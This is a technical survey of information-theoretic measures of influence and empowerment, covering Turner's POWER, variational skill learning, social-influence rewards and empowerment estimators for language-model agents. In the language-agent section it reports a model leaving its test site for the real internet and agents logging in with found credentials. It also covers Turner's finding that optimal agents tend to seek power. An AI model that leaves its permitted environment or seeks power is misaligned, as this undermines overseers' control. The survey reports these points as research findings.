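The hit rate, $P$, is the probability that the person attains the goal they are pursuing. The rate expected by chance, $q$, is the average number of goals that a course of events satisfies, divided by $N$. The right-hand side is the KL divergence between these two rates.

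For example, if an average dinner satisfies three of ten goals and diners get what they want 80% of the time, the chance rate is 0.3 and the hit rate is 0.8, so the floor is 0.77 bits.

Revelation is a mutual information, so it equals the KL divergence of the actual pairing of goals and events from a random pairing. The proof reduces each pair to a yes or no, according to whether the events satisfy the goal. The answer is yes with probability $P$ under the actual pairing and $q$ under the random one. Ignoring details can't increase a KL divergence, so the divergence of the actual yes-or-no distribution from the random one is at most the revelation.

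This is probably the closest measure to the log-ratio score that we can calculate from records of ordinary use. The ratio $P/q$ describes how much more often people attain their goals than they would by chance. At the original restaurant, the floor equals the KL score of 0.173 bits. As with any KL score, we also have to check whether $P$ is above or below $q$. A kitchen that always serves the wrong dish has a satisfaction floor of 1 bit, and we can detect the problem only by seeing that $P$ is below $q$.

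The theorem assumes that all goals are equally common, and its floor can be wrong if they aren't. In the lucky town, 90% of diners want soup and everyone gets it. Each dinner satisfies one of the two goals, so the chance rate is 0.5, and with a hit rate of 0.9 the formula gives 0.531 bits. The true revelation is zero because the dish is always the same. The same proof works for any mix of goals if $q$ is instead the success rate after we shuffle the recorded goals among the diners. In the lucky town this rate is also 0.9, so the floor is zero.

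Shuffling can't remove confounding. In the seasonal kitchen, where the weather influences both tastes and the menu, the hit rate is 0.9 and the shuffled rate is 0.5. The floor of 0.531 bits is a valid lower bound on how much the dish reveals about preferences, even though preferences have no influence on the dish. We can treat the floor as evidence of influence only if we know that the goals and outcomes don't share a cause.

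The records must also include what each person was trying to do and which goals the events satisfied. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose using the satisfaction floor to monitor how much power the users of an AI system retain. They advise against training the system to raise the floor, because the measurement becomes unreliable when the system is rewarded for it.

### Agreement in random environments

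The switchboard and the swapped wires are deliberately extreme examples. To compare the measures in less contrived cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In each state, a person had eight actions and five possible results with random probabilities. Each result was also a goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve their goal.

The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, revelation was 0.497 bits and the floor was 0.274 bits. The goal had an entropy of 2.32 bits, so an observer usually remained quite uncertain about it. Noise in the results accounted for 1.687 bits of the remaining uncertainty, and different goals leading to the same action accounted for 0.138 bits.

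They then compared which of the 50 states in each environment each measure ranked highest. Empowerment and revelation agreed on the best state in 57.8% of environments, and revelation and the floor agreed in 41.8%. Two random rankings of 50 states would agree on the best one only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement when they compare it to a coin flip. On average, the state with the highest floor had a higher revelation than about 96% of the states in its environment, so maximising the floor was a good way to find high revelation in these environments, though often not the highest.

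Agreement between the measures fell as the numbers of actions and results increased. The rank correlation between empowerment and revelation was 0.86 with three goals and four actions, but 0.70 with eight goals and 12 actions. Real environments are much larger than those tested.

The simulation also excluded both problems from the designed examples. Every outcome was something the person might want, so no influence was irrelevant, and nobody had swapped the wires. Each episode lasted one step, and the person knew all the probabilities. The results therefore show that the measures can disagree even in favourable conditions, but not how often they disagree in practice.

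### Average achievable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define POWER, the measure mentioned earlier that averages achievable reward over many possible reward functions. A reward function $R$ gives every state of the world a number, and $V^*_R(s)$ is the largest total reward that an agent starting in state $s$ can expect if it acts optimally. Later rewards count for less, by a factor of $\gamma$ per step. The definition is

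$$\mathrm{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

It leaves out the reward for the current state, because the agent can't control the state it is already in. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random number, which is due entirely to luck. If the agent can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, it can pick the better of two random numbers, and its POWER is 2/3. With $k$ such options, its POWER is $k/(k+1)$, so the ninth option adds much less than the second. The agent's influence in bits is 0, 1 and $\log_2 k$ in the three cases.

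The values also depend on which rewards we consider likely. If the only possible reward function gives a reward for being in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore compare states across every way of reassigning the rewards. If one state offers copies of all of another state's options and some more, it has at least as much POWER as the other under at least half of these reassignments. They use such results to show that optimal agents tend to keep their options open.

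Turner and colleagues also give examples where their measure seems better than empowerment. In one, the number of states an agent can reach depends on whether it takes an odd or even number of steps, so its empowerment does not converge as the horizon grows. In another, two states have the same empowerment at every horizon, but only one lets the agent choose an intermediate reward and a final reward independently. They suggest that a capacity based on whole courses of events could solve such problems. Closed-loop empowerment is a measure of this kind.

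Swapping the wires doesn't lower POWER, because POWER assumes optimal behaviour and an optimal agent would press the other button. This assumption can be unrealistic, since it implies that anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to choose the winning one. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version based on the best policy the agent knows. In their example, an agent can reach three final states easily, but two others require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing about the environment has a POWER of 1/2. Knowing how to reach the three easy states raises it to 3/4, and knowing how to reach all five raises it to 5/6.

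But averaging over so many reward functions brings back the problem of the switchboard. In three steps, a person can produce 64 final patterns of switches but can end up in only five places, the four rooms and the hall. If only the final state brings a reward, and each final state's reward is independent and random, an optimal agent can expect 64/65 from the board and only 5/6 from the doors. Individual power is also higher for the board, at 6 bits compared with 2.32 for the doors, if we count every final state as a goal. The doors score higher only if someone has decided that people might want to enter a room but wouldn't care about a particular pattern of switches.

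## Estimating influence and rewarding agents for it

We can calculate empowerment exactly in a kitchen with two dishes, because we can list every action and outcome and we know all the probabilities. We can't do this for a robot that sees through a camera. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, show that the exact calculation, which uses the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, takes time proportional to $N^K S^2$ for $N$ actions, $K$ steps and $S$ states. For vision, the number of states is an even bigger problem than the number of action sequences, because a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has $2^{400}$ possible states, or more than $10^{120}$. The algorithm also needs the probability of every result of every action sequence, which an agent in an unfamiliar place doesn't know.

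Researchers estimate influence from samples. An estimate that takes little compute can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that lead to high reward.

### Guessing the cause from the outcome

Many of these estimates use a bound that David Barber and Felix Agakov published in the early 2000s. Start with mutual information as the reduction in uncertainty about the preference:

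$$I(V;O) = H(V) - H(V \mid O)$$

The second term depends on $P(v \mid o)$, the probability of each preference once we have seen the outcome, which we usually don't know. We can replace it with a decoder $q(v \mid o)$, typically a neural network that learns from examples to guess the preference from the outcome. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the decoder can't on average give the real preference a higher log probability than the true distribution does:

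$$\sum_v P(v \mid o)\log_2 q(v \mid o) \;\le\; \sum_v P(v \mid o)\log_2 P(v \mid o)$$

Averaging over outcomes and adding $H(V)$ to both sides gives

$$I(V;O) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(v \mid o) - \log_2 p(v)\big]$$

The gap between the two sides is the average KL divergence of $P(V \mid o)$ from the decoder's estimate, so the bound is exact if the estimate equals $P(V \mid o)$.

The expression in brackets is an estimated log-ratio score. By Bayes' rule, $P(v \mid o)/p(v)$ equals $P(o \mid v)/P(o)$, so learning the outcome multiplies the probability of the preference by the same factor as learning the preference multiplies the probability of the outcome. At the original restaurant with evenly split preferences, the dish matches the preference 74% of the time. The table shows the results when the decoder always guesses that diners wanted the dish they got, with different degrees of confidence.

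| Decoder's confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average (the bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.263 | −0.322 | 0.111 |
| 74% (correct) | 0.566 | −0.943 | 0.173 |
| 95% | 0.926 | −3.322 | −0.178 |

The true mutual information is 0.173 bits in every row. An overconfident decoder can push the bound below zero, where it is uninformative. A low estimate may therefore mean that the agent has little influence or only that the decoder is bad.

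Even a perfect decoder can't remove confounding. In the seasonal kitchen, its score would reach the full 0.531 bits of observed dependence. The score measures influence only if nothing else that affects the outcome also affects $v$. The simplest way to ensure this is to draw $v$ at random.

Limited data is a further problem. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) points out that lower bounds on mutual information require exponentially many samples if they are to hold with high confidence for every possible distribution. In practice, researchers have to make assumptions about the distributions or do without a guarantee.

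Mohamed and Rezende applied the bound to empowerment, with a sequence of actions in place of the preference. One network proposes sequences for a given starting state, and a decoder predicts the sequence from the starting and final states. Training alternates between improving the two. The results come from the world, so the method doesn't need to calculate their probabilities, and the amount of computation grows only linearly with the number of steps and actions.

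Mohamed and Rezende checked the method in small worlds with at most 400 states, where exact calculation is possible. Their networks received only images as input. In a world with two rooms, the estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact five-step values and an $R^2$ of 0.90, which suggests that they ranked the states almost perfectly but were somewhat inaccurate in size. In larger worlds, an agent that sought high empowerment walled itself off from flowing lava and ran away from a predator.

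The bound assumes that the proposal network draws each action sequence based only on the starting state, so the actions are randomised. The final estimate is less reliable than the bound because it comes from a further network that learns to predict the empowerment of each state, and its predictions can be too high or too low.

### Learning skills without a task

*Variational Intrinsic Control* gives the agent a set of options instead of fixed action sequences. An option is a policy with a rule for when to stop, so the agent can react to events along the way. At the start of each episode, the program picks an option at random and the agent follows it. A decoder then predicts the option from the final state. The agent's reward is $\log q - \log p$, where $q$ is the probability the decoder assigns to the chosen option and $p$ is the probability of picking that option.

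In one experiment, an agent on a grid had 30 equally likely options, and random pushes disturbed 20% of its steps. A confident correct guess of the option from where the agent ended up was worth almost $\log_2 30$, or 4.9 bits. Two options that ended in the same place would be hard to tell apart and earn less. The agent learned to take each option to its own part of the grid without being told where to go.

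The method was hard to train. When the agent reached a new place, the decoder had not yet learned which option led there and its prediction was usually wrong, so the agent got a low reward for exploring. Training also failed when neural networks replaced a simpler linear method, unless the researchers held the reward fixed while the policy learned and held the policy fixed while the reward was updated.

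A second version does not use separate options. Its decoder uses the agent's final state to predict each action that led there. In a 25-by-25 grid with four rooms, this agent reached an estimated 8.7 bits of empowerment in 25 steps, equivalent to about 400 distinguishable destinations. With three movable blocks on a smaller grid, it reached 10.2 bits, or about 1,200 arrangements. When random pushes were added to the four-room grid, an agent that could react to them had the equivalent of 45.9 destinations, while one that chose all its moves in advance had 4.7.

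In another test, the agent saw pairs of handwritten digits. Its actions could raise or lower either digit, but the program picked the image of each digit at random from a large collection. The agent's estimated empowerment corresponded to 99.5 states, almost exactly the 100 pairs of digits it could control. The estimate excluded variation in handwriting, which the agent couldn't control.

*Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) later found that the second version's reward is biased, which keeps the agent from reaching its maximum empowerment.

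In 2018, Benjamin Eysenbach and three colleagues introduced the widely used method DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"). Its decoder predicts the skill from the states the agent visits, and each skill keeps the same probability throughout training. *IR-VIC* (2019) adopted the fixed probabilities in its own version of variational intrinsic control. If the probabilities change with the rewards, the agent practises its most recognisable skills more and more often, and the others get less chance to develop. However, fixed probabilities give the mutual information for only one mix of skills, which may be well below capacity.

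In all these methods, the program draws the skill at random, without regard to anything except perhaps the starting state, so the dependence between skill and result is causal. The estimates can still be far too low, because the decoder may be poor, the agent may not have learned everything it could do, and an estimate based on 30 skills cannot exceed 4.9 bits.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that skill learning maximises the same quantity as goal revelation, except that the hidden variable is the agent's own. Swapping the results of two skills is harmless, unlike swapping the wires behind a person's buttons, because a skill's number has no meaning until the agent learns that skill.

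### What skill learning can't deliver

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) proved in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that maximising mutual information doesn't generally give an agent a good skill for every task, even if it learns many skills.

One can describe each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible distributions form a solid shape with flat faces and corners. If rewards depend only on the state, some corner is always optimal, and every corner is optimal for some reward. An agent ready for every task would therefore need a skill at every corner.

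Skills that maximise mutual information lie at corners, so each is the best policy for some task, but there are few of them. As in the example of the kitchen that ran out of salad, the state distribution of every skill in the best mix must have the same KL divergence from the average over skills. With $|S|$ states, the average distribution has $|S|-1$ free numbers, and the shared divergence adds one more. Each skill imposes one equation on these $|S|$ unknowns, so apart from coincidences there can be at most $|S|$ distinct skills.

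The number of corners can be as high as $|A|^{|S|}$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ is the number of states. With ten states and four actions, there can be up to 1,048,576 corners but at most ten distinct skills. Asking the algorithm for more skills only produces duplicates. In one of the paper's examples with three states, the best mix uses only two skills.

Eysenbach and colleagues also proved a positive result about adapting to an unknown reward. Suppose an agent chooses a starting distribution over states, an adversary then picks the reward, and the agent adapts with a penalty equal to the KL divergence of its new distribution from the starting one. The starting distribution that minimises the worst-case sum of lost reward and adaptation penalty is the average state distribution of the skills that maximise mutual information, and the minimum equals the channel capacity.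 Both facts follow from the description of capacity as the smallest worst-case divergence from a single baseline distribution.

The practical value of this guarantee is doubtful because it assumes the agent can move directly from one distribution over states to another. A real agent must adjust the parameters of its policy and explore to find out what each adjustment does. The analysis also treats every skill as a separate policy, whereas DIAYN's skills share one neural network.

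More recent methods often replace mutual information. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) describes a class of methods that maximise the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least average distance we would have to move probability to turn one distribution into another. Once a decoder can tell two skills apart, separating them further does not increase mutual information, even if they end only a centimetre from each other. The Wasserstein distance still rewards the agent for going further, but it does not measure influence in bits.

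### Rewarding influence over other agents

The outcome can also be what somebody else does. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents an extra reward for changing other agents' actions. After agent $k$ acts, the program works out what another agent $j$ would probably have done if $k$ had acted differently. The reward for influencing $j$ is

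$$D\Big(P(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)\,\Big\|\,\sum_{a'} p(a')\,P(a_j \mid a', s_j)\Big)$$

where $s_j$ is what $j$ observes and $p(a')$ is how often $k$ takes each action in that situation. This is the KL score of $k$'s action, with $k$'s usual behaviour as the baseline, and it averages to the mutual information between the two agents' actions in that situation.

The researchers tested the reward in two games where agents collect apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. In Harvest, apples run out if agents pick them too greedily. Agents with the influence reward eventually collected significantly more apples as a group than agents without it, including a comparison group whose agents could see one another's actions. The results come from five random seeds run with each method's best settings.

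In one Cleanup run, the influential agent moved only when it was chasing an apple, so a neighbour could infer from its movement that there was an apple out of view. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the influential agent moves 10% of the time, and the neighbour goes north with probability 0.9 if it sees movement and 0.2 otherwise. The influential agent then receives a reward of 1.28 bits for moving and 0.02 bits for standing still. The rare action gets a much higher reward, just as rare preferences do.

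In a second experiment, agents could send each other symbols, and the influence reward trained only the choice of symbol. Listeners learned how to act from game rewards alone, so they had no reason to respond to a useless message. Agents that were more easily influenced tended to earn higher rewards themselves, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest across 100 combinations of settings and seeds. Influence was above its average in fewer than 10% of time steps. Jaques and colleagues caution that honest signals may depend on repeated interaction, because an agent that lies gradually loses its influence.

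The reward doesn't distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence, so an agent can also earn it by getting in another agent's way. The researchers acknowledge that influence through actions needn't be cooperative, though it turned out to help in these games.

In the first experiment, the program had access to the other agent's policy and could run it with a different input. If the program holds the other agent's observations and memory fixed, this is a true intervention on a known mechanism, and the KL score is exact apart from sampling error. In a third experiment, each agent learned a model to predict the others from their observed behaviour. The agents still earned more reward than the previous best in both games, but their influence estimates were less reliable. The estimates could be too high or too low if the model was wrong about actions that an agent rarely took, or if its inputs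 left out a common cause.

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), each agent seeks control over its own future states and treats the others as a source of interference. Whether an agent behaves selfishly or altruistically depends on whose empowerment it maximises. The calculation needs no learned approximation. The paper leaves influence over others for future work.

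### When a robot can move an object

A robot arm can affect a block on a table only when it is close enough. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to find these moments automatically so that the robot could learn more from them. A neural network predicts the block's next position from the current state and the robot's action. The program then draws $K = 64$ random actions $a_1, \dots, a_K$ and compares the predictions:

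$$C(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} D\Big(P(o \mid s,a_i)\,\Big\|\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}P(o \mid s,a_k)\Big)$$

The researchers call this score causal action influence. It is zero if the block will move the same way whatever the robot does, because all the predictions are then the same. Otherwise it is positive.

The influence score describes a situation, not a particular action. A gripper next to the block scores highly even if it is about to move away, because a different action would have pushed the block. Random actions are enough to detect influence, because if the block's position depends on the action under one policy that gives every action some chance, it does so under all such policies.

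The score is also a single-state version of Janzing and colleagues' arrow-cutting measure. If the robot's actions are random and independent of the state, the strength of the arrow from action to block equals the average of $C(s)$ over all states.

In a simulated task where an arm picks up a block, the researchers compared the score with other ways to detect possible influence. They used pairs of moments, one when the arm could affect the block and one when it couldn't, and the score was higher for the former in 97% of pairs. The figure was 79% for a contact sensor, which misses moments when the arm could reach the block but isn't touching it, and 46% for an earlier method based on a network's attention weights. The correct answers were approximate because they came from a rule about how far the arm could move in one step.

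Seitzer and colleagues then used the score to speed up learning in three ways:

- As a bonus reward, it let the arm reach a 60% success rate about four times faster. Without any other reward, the arm learned to grasp the block, lift it and hold it in the air within 2,000 episodes. Too large a bonus distracted the arm from its task.
- When exploring, the arm chose the sampled action with the highest KL score instead of a random one. This roughly halved the experience it needed.
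- The arm replayed past episodes more often if it had had more influence in them. It learned 1.5 to 2.5 times faster than with a standard method that replays surprising experiences.

With all three together, the arm succeeded 95% of the time after 3,000 episodes.

A model predicts the effects of 64 random actions, most of which the robot never carries out. The model learned from the robot's own behaviour during training, which the researchers acknowledge can bias its predictions. Hidden common causes are not a problem in the simulations, because the robot sees the full state. With a perfect model, the estimate would on average be a lower bound on the mutual information for random actions, which is itself at most the one-step empowerment. The estimate could never exceed $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits. A learned model removes this guarantee, and so does the approximate formula for the divergences.

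Newer work also tries to identify which influences matter for the task. Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025) present a method for this in *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, using the example of a robot arm that has to get a ball into a goal. The method first infers which features of the state affect the reward, and creates extra training examples by swapping the irrelevant features between recorded episodes. It then gives more weight to the parts of each action that affect the reward, and adds an empowerment term that favours actions with predictable consequences. It outperformed existing methods across 39 simulated tasks, including some where the robot learned from images.

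This method builds its causal graph from recorded behaviour, not from interventions. Time order rules out some mistakes, since a reward can't affect an earlier action. But if something outside the record influences both the action and the reward, the method may infer a link that doesn't exist. Any such mistake also affects the empowerment term, so we can't treat its value as a lower bound on the robot's influence.

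### Estimating the empowerment of language-model agents

A language model that browses the web or calls software tools raises a new difficulty in estimating influence, because its observations are text. A program that counts outcomes would treat "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different, even though they describe the same state. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) developed EELMA, an estimator for this setting, in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*.

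They measure what they call effective empowerment, the information that an action gives about a later state under the agent's actual policy:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(\text{later state} \mid \text{current state, action})}{P(\text{later state} \mid \text{current state})}\right]$$

The later state is a random number of steps ahead, with fewer steps more likely. Despite its name, the measure doesn't maximise over policies, so it captures the influence shown in the agent's behaviour rather than the agent's capacity for influence.

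EELMA turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. It then trains a network to pick out the real later observation from a batch that also contains observations from other runs. The network does this both from the current observation alone and from the current observation and action together. The difference between the two scores estimates the log ratio.

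In text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the researchers compared EELMA's estimates with direct counts and found rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. When they rephrased the observations in varied language, EELMA's typical error in the grid world was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for counting. Agents had less influence when they didn't reason in writing before acting. In the Tower of Hanoi, their effective empowerment fell from 0.29 to 0.09 bits.

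The main test used WebArena, a set of realistic websites with tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, all now well behind the best systems. On three of the four types of website, effective empowerment correlated at 0.83 to 0.94 with a score that rewards fast success. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, perhaps because its tasks also required reasoning about prices. Across all 16 combinations of model and website, the correlation was only 0.39, but none of the simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, exceeded 0.16.

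Some of the high scores came from influence that was useless for the task, like the switchboard that does nothing for a person who wants to enter a room. In 40% of its runs on the Reddit tasks, Qwen left the test site for the real internet, where it reached many different pages but solved no tasks. In τ-bench, a customer-service test, larger models had higher effective empowerment and succeeded more often on airline tasks. But on retail tasks, where all the models nearly always failed, the smallest ones scored highest because they invented invalid commands that produced a variety of error messages.

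Song and colleagues also tested whether the measure can detect when an agent gains access to more of its environment. They hid a username and password on a shopping site, and GPT-4o with a short memory logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Typing a valid password scored 0.154 bits on average, and typing an invalid one scored −0.112. A true KL score is never negative, and they attribute the negative values to their approximation. An error of this size is nearly as large as the score for a valid password, so the comparison between the two scores is more trustworthy than either score alone.

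The estimate could be too high or too low. Each of the two training objectives gives a lower bound on a mutual information, but the difference between two lower bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true difference.

The data also come from the agent's ordinary behaviour, without randomised actions. The agent's instructions include a goal, which affects both its current action and its later ones, but the estimator doesn't account for it. Suppose an agent clicks a dead link whenever it is looking for a printer, and never when it is looking for a camera. The click does nothing, but it predicts that the agent will end up on a page about printers, so it gets a positive score. The goal is a confounder, as the season was in the kitchen example. Researchers could check how much this matters by replacing the agent's action with a random one at a few random moments and then letting the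 agent continue as usual.

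## Assistants that maximise a person's influence

An agent can be rewarded for a person's influence instead of its own. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that controls four doors and doesn't know where a person wants to go. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot guesses B and opens only that one. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment would open both B and C. If the person can also stay put, opening B raises their empowerment from 0 to 1 bit, and opening C as well raises it to 1.585 bits. Opening A and D too would add nothing, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

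The main alternative is for the assistant to infer the person's goal from their behaviour. In an "assistance game", the two work towards the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. This approach can fail if people act in ways that the assistant's model doesn't predict, or if their real goal isn't among those the assistant considers. Even an assistant that infers the goal correctly may do too much. If heavy objects block a hallway, it could carry the person to the other end, whereas an assistant that maximises the person's empowerment would clear a path and let them walk.

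Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani suggested in 2017 that empowerment could replace Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which tell robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves. They combined the person's empowerment, the robot's own empowerment and the person's influence over the robot. A robot could calculate these quantities without a definition of words like "harm". Du and colleagues describe this work as conceptual and went on to test an assistant with real users.

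### Moving blocks and landing a spacecraft

Du and colleagues began with a simulated person on a grid who couldn't move the blocks in their way. An assistant could move the blocks but didn't know which cell the person wanted to reach. To estimate the person's empowerment, the assistant sampled 1,000 possible futures and took the logarithm of the number of distinct final arrangements of the person and blocks. The table shows the results of 100 trials in which blocks surrounded the person in the middle of the grid.

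| Assistant | Person reaches the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from all cells | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Maximises a simpler stand-in | 100% | 6.71 |

Goal inference works best when the list of candidate goals is short and correct. When it fails, the assistant has usually put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waits next to the block, which gives the assistant no further evidence, so the block stays there. An assistant that maximises empowerment would move the block because the block restricts the person, but this kind of assistant takes longer to get the person to the goal.

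The stand-in in the last row is the variance of the final positions after random actions, which is much faster to compute than channel capacity. It isn't measured in bits, and noise can raise it without any increase in control. If random gusts scatter a spacecraft over a wide area whatever the pilot does, the variance is high but the capacity is zero. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the stand-in assumes noise is low and the same everywhere.

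They used this stand-in to train a copilot for Lunar Lander, a video game in which players land a spacecraft between two flags. The copilot could override the player's commands but couldn't see the flags. On average, 20 participants landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot was trained with the variance bonus, and 17% of the time when it was trained without it. Participants found that the copilot made parts of the task easier. They also gave it higher ratings for control, but this difference wasn't significant after correction for the number of questions.

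The copilot helped mainly by keeping the spacecraft stable, but some participants noticed that they had less control over the side thrusters. When the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot kept the spacecraft hovering and prevented the player from landing. This happened because a spacecraft in the air has more possible futures than one on the ground, whether or not the player wants to land.

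### From an informal argument to a guarantee

Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) proposes the same objective for very capable AI. Power is useful for almost any long-term goal, so Cannell argues that a safe AI only needs to empower people and can do without a detailed model of human values. Such an AI would have to model itself and others anyway, so a selfish AI and an altruistic one could differ only in whose empowerment they maximise.

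The argument is informal. As early evidence, Cannell cites experiments by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues, who counted the states another agent could reach instead of calculating capacity. The two measures are equivalent in simple deterministic worlds. In the experiments, the assistant opened a door for a "leader" and got out of the way so that the leader could collect a reward at the end of a tunnel. With a shorter planning horizon, the assistant blocked the tunnel, because the leader would have had fewer options inside it.

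People often choose to have fewer options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a couple who have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant shouldn't try to prevent such a choice. Cannell replies that the values that depart most from empowerment are also the most likely to change over the long run, so building them into an AI would be risky. That may be a reason not to fix people's values permanently, but it doesn't address what the couple want now.

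Cannell also discusses a problem with capacity itself. Some sequence of keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so under a naive calculation you already control that money. Cannell proposes counting only actions that an agent could realistically work out.

Myers and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring what people actually do. They reward the assistant for raising the person's "effective empowerment", a measure of the influence shown in the person's behaviour. Song and colleagues later applied this measure to language-model agents and estimated it in much the same way.

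Myers and colleagues tested the method on harder versions of the block-moving task and in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game. A program took the place of the person in every test, and in Overcooked it imitated recorded human play. The table gives the average game rewards in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Variance stand-in | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
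| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The variance method was worse than random help in all three kitchens, so the choice of stand-in matters a great deal.

Myers and colleagues also proved a link between effective empowerment and getting what one wants. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be effective empowerment, $J$ the person's average reward and $\beta$ how consistently the person picks better actions. Then, for a long enough horizon,

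$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

so high effective empowerment guarantees some average reward. The proof assumes that every state is reachable and that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. The second assumption does much of the work, because it rules out influence over things nobody wants, as in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' switchboard example.

### Language models that stop at a decision

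*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a coding assistant that suggests what a programmer might type next. Such assistants often write too much, and the programmer then has to find and fix the part that rests on a wrong assumption. The aim was for the assistant to write the obvious parts and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

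Their method, called Empower, takes an existing program, cuts it off at a random point and asks a language model how predictable the rest is. The assistant then trains on the longest continuation whose total probability is above a threshold:

$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\text{continuation} \mid \text{text so far}) < \eta$$

With $\eta = 0.32$, the continuation must have a probability of at least 80%. With $\eta = 4$, 1 in 16 is enough.

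This falls far short of calculating capacity. The information that the programmer's next piece of text gives about the finished program can't exceed the entropy of that text, so predictable text has little influence and the programmer loses little by letting the assistant write it. But unpredictable text can also have little influence. For example, a variable's name may be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does, yet the assistant would still stop there.

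In simulations, one language model played the programmer and another the assistant. On 554 competition problems, Empower more than doubled the success rate of the best alternative when the assistant was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards. Ellis and colleagues then asked 18 people to try an Empower assistant and an untrained version of the same model that could suggest at most 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time:

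| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Seventy-eight percent of participants said they would enjoy using Empower more. These results suggest that people like an assistant that interrupts less and leaves more of the decisions to them. They concern preferences and editing, so they don't show that people solved more problems.

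Goal inference has also made recent progress. In a building game, *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant to infer a builder's goal and work towards it. Simulated builders needed 179 actions with its help instead of 245 alone, and completed slightly more of the goal. An assistant that worked like autocomplete saved them only about five actions. When a goal becomes clear from the first few steps, an assistant that ignores it is much less helpful than it could be.

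### Permuted keys

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) point out in *First Contact* that influence doesn't measure how easy something is to use. If we randomly permute the keys of a keyboard, each key still produces one letter, so the information that passes from keypress to letter can stay the same, but most people would find the keyboard almost unusable. This is an argument, not an experimental result. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example of swapped wires generalises it to longer sequences of events.

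Reddy and colleagues' remedy assumes that people give more erratic commands when an interface confuses them. Let $s$ be the current state, $x$ the person's command and $s'$ the next state. They add the information that the state gives about the command to the information that the command gives about the next state:

$$I(s;x) + I(x;s' \mid s) = H(x) - H(x \mid s,s')$$

The first term should fall when people become confused, but confusion can raise the second term by the same amount. Suppose a screen shows A or B with equal probability, and the user must press the matching key on a keyboard with one key for each. Someone then swaps the keys, which confuses the user so much that they press one at random.

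| Keyboard | Screen to keypress | Keypress to letter | Total | Correct letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 100% |
| Swapped | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% |

The second column of figures also shows that one-step influence alone can favour the worse keyboard. When every key has a different effect, the total equals $H(x)$, so calculating it exactly wouldn't reveal the problem.

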